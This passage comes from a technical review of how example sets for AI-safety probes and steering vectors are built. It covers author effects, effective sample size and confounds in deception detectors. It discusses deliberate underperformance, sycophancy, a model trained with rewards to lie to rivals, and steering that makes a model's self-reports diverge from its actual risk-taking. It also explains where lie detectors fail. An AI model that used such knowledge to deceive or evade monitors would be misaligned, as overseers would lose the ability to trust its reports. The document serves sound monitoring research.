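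The line that Mukherjee and colleagues found comes closer to what a safety team needs. They fitted it on four models and used it to predict the fifth model's rates in other subjects from its rate in the training subject. The median R², the share of variation the predictions explained, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A team also has to fit a separate line for each new subject, so it can't predict misconduct in a subject nobody has tested.

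## How the author's wording and choices enter the definition

Thousands of examples can leave the limits of a behavior undefined if they all cover one subject. Most example sets also have one author, a person or a language model, who decides what a behavior such as dishonesty looks like, how to phrase the instruction and which questions to ask. The author may make only five such decisions for a set with hundreds of rows.

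### How five prompts become hundreds of rows

The easiest way to get positive examples of a trait is to tell the model to show it. Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this in their method for computing persona vectors, which other researchers have since adapted. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it for ten personality traits, such as "outgoing" and "careless". A language model reads a description of the trait and writes five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other suppresses it. The language model also writes forty questions, half for computing the vector and half for testing it, and a rubric for scoring the answers. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the vector is the difference between its average activations under each.

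*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) adapts the original recipe as one of nine ways to define risk-taking. According to the paper, the original recipe takes ten answers to each question under each instruction. Twenty questions therefore give 2,000 answers before filtering, all from only five pairs of instructions.

Other versions follow the same pattern. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as "jester" and "oracle". They paired every prompt with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. *Neural Transparency* (2025) gets 400 answers from five pairs of prompts written by Claude Haiku 3.5. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses one pair of prompts per trait and twenty questions.

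### What the extra rows are worth

Suppose an author writes k prompt pairs and combines each with the same m questions, which gives N = km rows. Each row is the difference between a positive and a negative activation. In one coordinate, let σ² be the variance of these differences across rows, and let r be the correlation between two rows that share a prompt pair. This correlation, called the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the variance that lies between prompt pairs rather than within them.

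The part that belongs to the prompt pair has variance rσ², and averaging over k pairs divides it by k. The rest has variance (1 − r)σ², and averaging divides it by N:

variance of the average = rσ²/k + (1 − r)σ²/N

More questions shrink only the second term. Since k = N/m, the whole expression equals (σ²/N) · [1 + (m − 1)r]. An average of independent rows would have variance σ² divided by their number, so the effective sample size is

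N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Five prompt pairs with 20 questions each give 100 rows. If the correlation between rows from the same pair is r = 0.5, those rows carry as much information as 100/10.5, or about 9.5, independent rows. As the number of questions per pair (m) grows, the effective sample size N_eff approaches k/r, where k is the number of pairs, so adding questions to these five pairs cannot raise it above 10.

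| Prompt pairs × questions | Rows | N_eff, r = 0.1 | N_eff, r = 0.5 | N_eff, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 200 | 200 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 × 20 | 100 | 34.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 × 240 | 1,200 | 48.2 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| 20 × 5 | 100 | 71.4 | 33.3 | 21.7 |

At r = 0.5, twenty prompt pairs with five questions each are equivalent to more than three times as many independent rows as five pairs with 240 questions each, although they use a twelfth of the total rows. For a behavior with a relative scatter τ of 24, 100 independent rows give an expected cosine of 0.90 with the true direction. If the 100 rows instead come from 20 pairs with five questions each, the expected cosine is 0.76, and if they come from five pairs with 20 questions each, it is 0.53.

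The value of r depends on the behavior and the prompts, but a developer can measure its effect by computing a separate direction from each prompt pair. Suppose each direction comes from many questions and the average cosine between directions is c. The average of k directions then has an expected cosine of 1/√(1 + (1/c − 1)/k) with the direction that unlimited prompts by the same author would give. For five pairs, the expected cosine is 0.91 if c is 0.5 and 0.75 if c is 0.2. A random split of the rows would not reveal the problem, just as it does not with near copies.

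Removing near copies helps only a little, because two prompts can share an author's assumptions without sharing many words. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which computes steering vectors from generated word lists, merges contrast pairs whose positive lists overlap by more than 85%, so that duplicates do not inflate the effective sample size.

### How much the instruction pair matters

In the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues, a whole training set depends on one prompt pair. The researchers insert a short factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, as the model's answer, once after an honest instruction and once after a dishonest one. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. It ignores the statement's last five tokens so that it cannot rely on whether the statement is true. A dataset has about 200 statements,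 which puts this design in the top row of the table above.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of four choices. They scored each probe on 150 answers from three deception datasets and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Options available | Share of variance in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 57 | 70.6% |
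| Layer | 3 | 2.7% |
| Dataset of facts | 12 | 2.5% |
| Which tokens to use | 5 | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | – | 23.6% |

Doubling the number of facts or switching to another subject therefore changes the part of the example set that matters least.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The design partly guarantees this result, because both classes contain the same facts and differ only in the instruction. One of the twelve datasets contained no facts. The share of variance that instructions or facts explain also depends on how widely each varies. The instructions ranged from telling white lies to forging evidence, while the facts were all brief statements. A dataset of long negotiations might have explained more of the variance.

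### Whether the control prompts inflated the share

Seven of the 57 instruction pairs were controls unrelated to deception, such as joking versus not joking, or taking words literally versus not. A probe trained on jokes should detect deception badly, so including it would add variance that has little to do with how carefully a developer must word a sensible instruction.

Natarajan and colleagues do not state whether the 2,000 probes included these controls. Crossing all 57 pairs with every other option would have taken 10,260 probes, so they must have left out some combinations. In another analysis, the controls' scores formed a separate cluster.

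A rough calculation shows how much the controls could inflate the instruction pair's share of the variance. If AUROC varies between the 50 other pairs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and all remaining choices and noise add another 0.05, the instruction pair explains 50% of the variance. Adding seven controls that score 0.20 lower on average raises its share to 73%. So the headline figure could be about 20 percentage points too high for developers who only consider instructions about honesty. The ranking would still hold, because removing the controls in this example raises the facts' share only from 2.5% to about 5%.

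### Matching the instruction to the deception

The average AUROC across ten test datasets was 0.689 with the default instruction, which tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. It was 0.797 with the best instruction for each dataset, out of those that target a specific type of deception. The gain varied greatly between datasets:

| Test dataset | Default instruction | Best targeted instruction |
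|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (persuading a user of a falsehood) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Doubling down on a lie under pressure | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than chance, so the default probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. In one scenario, which set truthfulness against loyalty to Boeing, the default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on the instruction to tell an overt lie did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The default instruction used the word "pretend", so its writer may have unintentionally defined deception as playing against a role.

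Picking the best of many probes exaggerates the gain. If sixteen probes were equally good and their scores differed only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest would still be about 0.05 above average. Noise of that size cannot explain the gain of 0.323 on the last dataset. The targeted instruction that worked best on that dataset was about giving convenient answers under pressure, which fits the dataset. For deliberate underperformance, an instruction about concealment worked best. Still, Natarajan and colleagues caution that the targeted instructions may have worked because of something else in their wording.

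Differently worded instructions often produced similar probe scores. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. The sixteen types of deception fell into four clusters, so the sixteen carefully separated instructions may have supplied only about four definitions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote nearly all the instructions, so the experiment shows how much the definition can vary when one author writes it in different ways, but not how much a change of author matters.

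### Changing the model that writes the prompts

Feng and colleagues varied the author by having four language models write the contrasting system prompts. They used the resulting vectors to steer Llama-3-8B, then measured its personality on PersonalityBench, a set of situational questions that other researchers had written.

| Author of the prompts | PersonalityBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
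| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B | 8.93 |

Fine-tuning scored 9.61, and even the vectors from the smallest author model scored 93% as high. Feng and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on one proprietary model. This is the best evidence here that the choice of author can matter little, and the outside test set strengthens it.

The differences are less trivial when compared with the gain over a simple alternative. Naming the trait with a single adjective in the prompt scored 8.39, which is 1.21 points less than the vectors from Claude's prompts. Replacing Claude with the smallest Qwen model lost 0.67 points, more than half of that gain. Scores also fell steadily as the model writing the prompts got smaller, so skill at writing prompts seems to matter.

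The four author models were not very independent. Three belong to the same model family, and all four followed the same procedure for the same ten traits. Feng and colleagues had already chosen what each trait meant, defining "careless", for example, as spontaneous, flexible and unconcerned with details. Swapping the author model therefore tested the effect of changing who carries out a definition more than the effect of changing who chooses it. An average over five personality dimensions can also hide a large change in one of them.

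### Changing the kind of text

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, computed vectors for "evil" from three kinds of text. They used OLMo-3-7B before its training as an assistant, when it continues texts but does not reliably follow instructions, so they wrote about a character called Alex. One kind of text described Alex and asked what he would do in some situation, another was a dialogue with him, and the third told a story about him. They steered the model with each vector on all three kinds of text, and a language model rated the evil in the output from 0 to 100. Without steering, the ratings were below 2.

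| Source of the vector | Increase on descriptions | Increase on dialogues | Increase on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| All three combined | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 |

Every vector raised the ratings on every kind of text, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The increase depended far more on the kind of text a vector was tested on than on the kind it was derived from. Averaged over the three separate vectors, ratings rose by 22 points on dialogues and 5 on stories, whereas each vector's average increase across the kinds of text was between 10 and 13 points. The story vector, rather than the dialogue vector, had the largest effect on dialogues.

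The cosine similarity between any two vectors was below 0.5, so similar average effects again came from quite different directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that each kind of text brought out different facets of the persona. They also sorted the evil answers behind their vectors into a psychologist's four categories of motive: harm as a means to an end, revenge for a wounded ego, harm in the name of an ideal, and pleasure in cruelty. Answers motivated by a wounded ego or an ideal were rare at every stage of the model's training, which they attribute partly to their own prompts. A safety team that used these vectors to watch for a model that harms people for a cause would be relying on examples that mostly showed other motives.

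### Choosing examples and choosing words

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated interpretability, separates an author's choice of examples from the author's wording. A language model reads texts that activate a sparse-autoencoder feature and writes an explanation of the feature. Another model then scores the explanation by using it to predict when the feature is active. The researchers changed one step at a time and measured how consistently the scores ranked about 250 features.

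The consistency measure is again the intraclass correlation, with features in place of prompt pairs. A value near 1 means the scores reflect stable differences between features, and a value near 0 means they mostly reflect the step that changed. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. In the simulation test, the scoring model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and in the detection test, it picks out the texts that activate the feature.

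| What changed | Simulation, Pythia / Apertus | Detection, Pythia / Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Paraphrase of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

Rewording the explanation changed the ranking little, using a different author changed it more, and drawing new examples almost erased it. On one of the four scoring tests, however, scores were unreliable even after a paraphrase. Average scores stayed fairly steady in most conditions, so researchers who looked only at averages would not have noticed these effects. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that these choices account for more variance than differences in autoencoder design, which researchers often use the scores to compare.

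In the deception probes, the wording of the instruction mattered and the examples hardly did, because the same facts appear in both classes and only the instruction defines deception. In automated interpretability, by contrast, the example texts define the feature for the explaining model. In both cases, the result depends most on the part of the material that contains the definition, so a developer should vary that part first.

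The choice of author matters most when the name of the behavior can mean many things, as "deception" can, and when the tool has to work on cases that someone else collected. The choice matters less when several authors follow one detailed description of a familiar trait and the test is an average steering effect. Quite different vectors can have nearly the same average effect, whereas a probe has to rank individual answers correctly.

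### What earlier research found about annotators

Researchers met the same problem when they paid people to write training examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used BERT, a language model from 2018, to study three language-understanding datasets in which a few workers had written most of the examples.

BERT could often identify who wrote an example. In OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 science questions, one worker had written 24% of the examples, and BERT identified that worker's questions with an F1 score of 0.8. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised BERT's accuracy in answering the questions from 52.2% to 56.4%, so a writer's habits carried some information about the right answer. The order of examples in a prompt can also affect a model without anyone intending it.

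Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on writers whose examples it had not seen in training. They chose five groups of five writers and compared accuracy on each group's examples with accuracy on a random split of the same size. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for all five groups. In CommonsenseQA, with 132 writers, the difference ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 7. In MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples by 380 writers, the difference stayed within 5 points.

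To test whether some writers had simply asked harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of one prolific writer's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets, so those questions were not inherently hard. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI. They suggest that a larger dataset with work spread more evenly among writers is less vulnerable, and recommend that no writer contribute to both the training and test sets.

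The problem is worst when different authors write the positive and negative examples. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* tested a detector for models that deliberately underperform. The detector caught 89% of cases when the texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model. It had learned to recognize which model wrote a text, and could even tell two models' honest texts apart.

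### Leaving one author out

The remedy is to recruit several authors who each work from a short statement of the behavior, without seeing the others' prompts. Each author writes both positive and negative examples, so that an author's style can't reveal the class.

The formula for effective sample size also applies to prompts grouped by author. If two prompts by the same author correlate at 0.3, twenty prompts by one author are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or 3.0, independent prompts, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 3.3. Twenty prompts split evenly among five authors are equivalent to 10.5.

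To test whether the definition still depends on its authors, the developer trains the probe on examples from four of the five authors, tests it on the fifth author's examples, and repeats this until every author has been left out once. The developer compares each result with a random split of the same size, as in the experiments on annotators. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on random splits but 0.80 on the fifth author's examples. The developer can then move a tenth of that author's examples into the training set. If the AUROC on the rest recovers, the probe had lacked something specific to this author, and the examples were not simply too hard. The developer still has to read them to find out whether the author has a different style or a different idea of the behavior. A difference in style calls for more authors, but if two authors mean different things by "deception", more data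 will only average the two meanings.

The lowest of the five results matters as much as the mean, because the people or models the probe later monitors will resemble some authors more than others. After the test, the developer can train the final probe on all five authors' data.

This test isolates the author better than a test on somebody else's benchmark. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of a test dataset, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest of it for nine of the ten datasets, compared with an average of 0.797 for the best targeted instructions. But the benchmarks differ from the training data in scenarios as well as authors, and they contain answers the model wrote itself instead of inserted facts, so the gap can't be attributed to wording alone.

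Language models are convenient authors, but five copies of one model with different random seeds are closer to one author than to five. Models from different companies are better, ideally with a few people as well. Even these authors may agree because they learned from similar texts or received the same one-sentence description. If that description is too narrow, every author will follow it, and the probe will pass the test each time.

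## When every example shares the same flaw

A mistake that every author shares is a form of *bias*, which in statistics is the part of an estimate's error that stays the same in every sample. *Variance* is the part that changes from one sample to the next. More examples reduce the variance but not the bias.

### How an estimate settles on the wrong direction

Suppose a developer wants a direction for lying. In every positive example the model lies while playing a character, and in every negative example it answers truthfully as itself. Let u be the change in mean activation that comes from lying and c the change that comes from playing a character, and suppose the two are perpendicular. The difference-in-means direction is then

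r̂ = u + c + e

where e is the sampling error. With n examples per class, the expected squared distance between this estimate and the direction the developer wanted is

E‖r̂ − u‖² = ‖c‖² + 2dσ²/n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n, so the estimate converges to u + c. The table assumes the classes are separated by 0.5 in each dimension.

| Examples per class | Split-half cosine | Cosine with lying, if c is as long as u | Cosine with lying, if c is twice as long |
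|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

A developer who checks only the split-half cosine sees steady progress, although the estimated direction hardly gets closer to the one for lying after the first hundred examples. A held-out test set from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the confound moves the two classes further apart and so raises the AUROC.

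### Nine ways to build a direction for risk-taking

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, published in October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues built directions for risk-taking in nine ways. They tested each direction on what a model does and what it reports about itself, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers measured behavior with two games that psychologists use. In the Columbia Card Task, the model states how many of 32 face-down cards it would turn over, knowing that most cards earn points but a loss card brings a penalty and ends the round. In the balloon task, it states how many times it would pump a balloon, given that each pump earns money but a burst loses all of it. The researchers measured self-report with two questionnaires. DOSPERT covers 30 specific risks, such as betting a day's income on a horse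 race. BFI-44 covers general personality and has no items about risk, so the researchers scored it against the profile typical of human risk-takers.

The nine methods used four kinds of example. Two methods used instructions about the game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". Two compared the model's activations on rounds where it chose high numbers with those on rounds where it chose low ones, without any written contrast. Three used descriptions of a risk-taking person, such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure". The last two used broad personality profiles (outgoing, careless, calm) that didn't mention risk.

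Pushing a model's activations in any direction changes its answers somewhat, so an effect above zero proves little. As a control, Kocielnik and colleagues also steered each model with eight random directions, at the same layers and matched strengths. For every direction, they measured the swing, the difference between the model's answers with the direction added and with it subtracted. They divided each swing by the standard deviation of the random directions' swings. A method passed this control only if its average swing was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the random average, in the intended direction. Each cell in the table is one combination of method, model and game.

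| Source of the direction | Behavior: cells that cleared the control | Behavior: median swing | Self-report: median swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about the game | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (specific risks) |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The descriptions and profiles beat the control in 31 of 40 self-report cells but in none of the 40 behavioral cells, so a developer who tested them with a questionnaire would have concluded that they worked. Weak steering can't explain this gap. Raising the steering strength to eight times the usual level didn't help, and the same texts used as prompts also affected self-report much more than behavior, even though prompts moved the models about 11 times as far as steering did.

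The examples taken from the model's own choices defined something closer to "choose a high number of cards" than to risk-taking in general. The directions built from them look best in the table, but a direction built from one game kept only 7% of its effect on the other.

### What random directions cannot rule out

Dividing by the random swings also makes the models easier to compare. On the card task, the methods' swings varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral, and the random directions showed a similar difference. But on the questionnaire about specific risks, the adjustment made the models' results more uneven, so the 33.4 is less reliable than the other figures.

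A random direction measures the effect of an arbitrary push, but it almost never contains the same confound as the examples. The researchers tested for confounds separately, with twelve directions built from surface features of the games and questionnaires. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with "Always turn over few cards", neither of which mentions risk. It had a larger effect on the card task than the direct instruction to take risks (2.9 versus 1.9 in log-odds).

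They then subtracted from each steering vector whatever it shared with the twelve surface directions. The game instructions kept 32% of their behavioral effect on average (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), or 14% when vectors with large effects are given more weight. The remaining effect did not exceed the control at any strength. The own-choice directions kept 74% of their behavioral effect, and the three kinds of direction that affected self-report kept about two thirds of their effect on it.

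Subtracting the direction for large quantities may have removed part of the intended behavior along with the shortcut, because a player takes risks in this game by turning over more cards. The comparison between sources also isn't perfectly controlled. The researchers recorded activations for the game instructions at the point where the model decides, but recorded them for most descriptions of a person on neutral text. The prompt results make this difference an unlikely explanation for the main finding, since prompting doesn't involve recording activations.

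The two kinds of direction can be combined, which is the practical danger for an auditor. When the researchers added a direction for risky behavior to a reversed direction for self-report, or reversed the behavior direction instead, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions 77% of the time.

### Lie detectors that measure obedience

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) that some lie detectors partly measure whether the model is following instructions. They had three models answer 1,486 factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They counted a character's false answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says by default.

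In this form, the prompt gives the label away, since every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. Three further tests reversed a likely confound:

- **Likelihood:** Earlier turns in the conversation reward false answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
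- **Character's belief:** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves it free to disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the choices are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes and a version of one of them adapted to chat. The table shows the AUROC of five of these nine probes for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

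| Training examples | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, answered "yes" and "no" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| 129,776 true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
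| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |

The first two rows show that the amount of data can matter little. One probe came from a single contrast pair and the other from the largest dataset in the study, yet both ranked almost every obedient wrong answer as more honest than the disobedient correct one. The large dataset did help with the character prompts. Only one of the nine probes scored above 0.5 on compliance in this model, but it scored 0.196 on the original prompts.

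Placing an answer after a prompt that didn't produce it could itself confuse a probe. A control experiment tested this by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt. The average AUROC was 0.798, compared with 0.676 after the character prompts, so the unnatural placement alone doesn't explain the failures.

Whether a probe picks up the confound also depends on the model. In Gemma 3 27B, the single-pair probe scored 0.492 on the compliance test and the large-dataset probe scored 0.989. In Gemma 4 31B, they scored 0.970 and 0.355. A developer who tests an example set on one model and finds no confound still has to repeat the test on the next model.

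### Two labels that never disagree

The compliance test reveals a confound by using cases where the confound and the truth differ. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studies what happens when the training examples contain no such cases. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On every ally trial, the true bit is also the answer the model should give. A probe trained only on these trials could be detecting either one, a problem Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*.

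On rival trials, the label for the truth and the label for the expected answer are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.01 for the truth scores 0.99 for the expected answer. A developer who saw only the 0.01 might conclude that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the last layer, a probe trained only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them.

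The labels also don't determine which of the two a probe will follow. In two other models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu then compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under one system prompt, one trained under that prompt and the other under a different one. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

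The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models deceived reliably in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

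Aliasing could also explain why Natarajan and colleagues' default probe scored below chance on lies about known facts, although Jayabahu doesn't claim that it does.

### Which kinds of lying a probe transfers to

A probe that avoids these confounds may still cover only one kind of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others and on most earlier tests of deception. But they did barely better than chance on two further kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

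One of these was sycophancy. The model first answered a science or mathematics question on its own, then saw it again from a user who claimed expertise and gave an answer. If the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the user, the researchers counted this as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same user gave the answer the model already believed, so the model agreed with the user in both cases. Some of the changed answers may not be lies, because the model could have changed its mind in deference to the user's claimed expertise.

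In the other kind, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues count a *true* statement as the lie, because the user expects a false one. Von Klinski and colleagues instead count a character's false statement as the lie in such cases. A probe that tracks literal truth should therefore fail one test and pass the other. More examples can't resolve this, because the two teams disagree about what lying is.

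Training a model to be an assistant seems to make sycophancy harder to detect. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth, except ethics, had an AUROC on sycophancy of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version, both too low for a monitor.

Ying and colleagues could explain nearly all the differences in transfer with a modified cosine similarity between two probes' weights, a and b:

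cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test set. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples, so directions in which those activations hardly vary have almost no effect on the result. The formula explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. Two probes with low ordinary cosine similarity may therefore still make nearly the same decisions. But the formula requires one probe from the test domain, so a developer can't use it to predict transfer to a kind of lie that has no labeled examples.

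### Examples that break the correlation

If the confound appears in a share p of the positive examples and a share q of the negative ones, it adds (p − q)c to a difference-in-means direction. In the example at the start, p is 1 and q is 0. The confound cancels if the model plays a character in half the lies and half the truthful answers. If only one lie in a hundred happens outside a role and q is still 0, 99% of the confound remains.

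A probe trained by regression can need far fewer exceptions. In the same example without noise, a single lie told outside a role would be enough to make a weakly penalized logistic regression drop the character feature, because the lying feature alone then separates the classes with the widest gap. Real activations are noisy, so a real probe needs more than one such lie.

Von Klinski and colleagues used this repair on the probe in the last row of their table. They added questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, with an instruction to answer "No" whatever the question. The training set contained both answers, with "Yes" labeled as honest, and these examples made up a third of the data. AUROC on the compliance test rose from 0.105 to 1.000, which is unsurprising because the new examples target that confound. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on the character prompts is better evidence,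 since the training data contained no such characters. A version that didn't introduce chemical symbols as a new subject did equally well.

The fix worked less well in other models. In Gemma 3, the new probe scored 0.900 on the character prompts, below the 0.934 of the probe trained on the largest dataset, and only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Passing the three confound tests also doesn't guarantee a high score on the character prompts. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but 0.171 on those prompts, so at least one important confound is still unidentified.

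Jayabahu's second probe uses the same repair, adding rival trials on which the two labels disagree. It also had about 700 training examples, compared with 350 for the first, so the experiment doesn't show how much the larger set contributed. But extra ally trials could not have settled which label the probe should follow, since the two labels agree on all of them. The repaired probe was still limited, with AUROC falling as low as 0.282 when Jayabahu applied directions trained on the stated bit to the version where the model has to infer it.

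Bürger and colleagues found a simpler case in 2024. A truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixed truth with whether the statement was affirmative, and adding negated statements separated the two. In each case, the researchers had to suspect a particular confound before they could write examples to remove it.

### Mixing domains

A developer who doesn't know what the confound is can collect examples from many domains and hope that no confound is common to all of them. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, it performed about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe, including on sycophancy and the reversed expectations. A common direction therefore existed despite the poor transfer between domains, but examples from a single domain were not enough to identify it.

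They tested the combined probe on new examples from the domains it had trained on, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work on a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues recommend using the most diverse data possible, but warn that even this can't guarantee coverage.

A direction that detects lies in every domain may still be a bad one to steer with. In Llama-8B, steering with directions specific to one domain raised the log-probability of correct answers to factual questions, relative to wrong ones, by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the questions were all factual, which favored directions from factual domains.

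### Choosing a subspace that transfers

Researchers can also keep a probe from using the parts of the activations most likely to mislead it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with role-played deception and tested them on other kinds of deception. They found the top 100 principal components, which are the directions in which the training activations varied most, and trained each probe on only some of them.

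They added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the result on labeled examples from the new domain. On average, 8 to 15 components were enough, so a good subset exists, but a developer without those labels can't find it this way. Choosing the components that the original probe relied on most gave no improvement over using all the activations.

Yoo and Skapars then tried a method that needs no data from the new domain. For each component, a language model read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated how well it would generalize. They kept the 19 components that got the highest rating in two separate runs.

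| AUROC on | All activations | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap in the first row and 25% in the second. A third test, in which the model denies insider trading when asked, left little room for improvement because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

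These results come from one model and one set of training examples, and a detector scoring 0.662 is still weak. The method also can't separate features that always vary together in the training data, because they end up in the same component. It is most useful when the examples contain the right distinction but the probe has put too much weight on something else.

### Stating a narrower purpose

Because of these failures, Natarajan and colleagues give up on a universal detector. They argue that an organization should state which kind of deception it fears and build a probe for that. A developer can target a particular kind by changing the wording of the training instruction. In their tests, matching the instruction to the type of deception helped much more than using the best general-purpose instruction, although they picked the matches after the tests.

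This result need not conflict with the success of the combined probe, because the two teams tested different things. Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on one pair of instructions and looked for one that worked everywhere. Ying and colleagues gave a single probe labeled examples from every domain. Both approaches require the developer to know in advance which kinds of lie matter.

A narrow purpose also settles questions that the examples leave open. A company that runs a storytelling service may not want an alarm every time a character says something false, so it could reasonably reject the labels that von Klinski and colleagues used. A company that gives medical information probably does want that alarm and could adopt them.

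A narrower claim is easier to test, but the probe can still fail the test. Even the best-matched probe for deliberate underperformance was weak. A probe for one kind of lie can also rely on a confound within that kind, so its developer still needs examples in which only the lie or only a likely confound is present.

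## What evidence a safety claim needs

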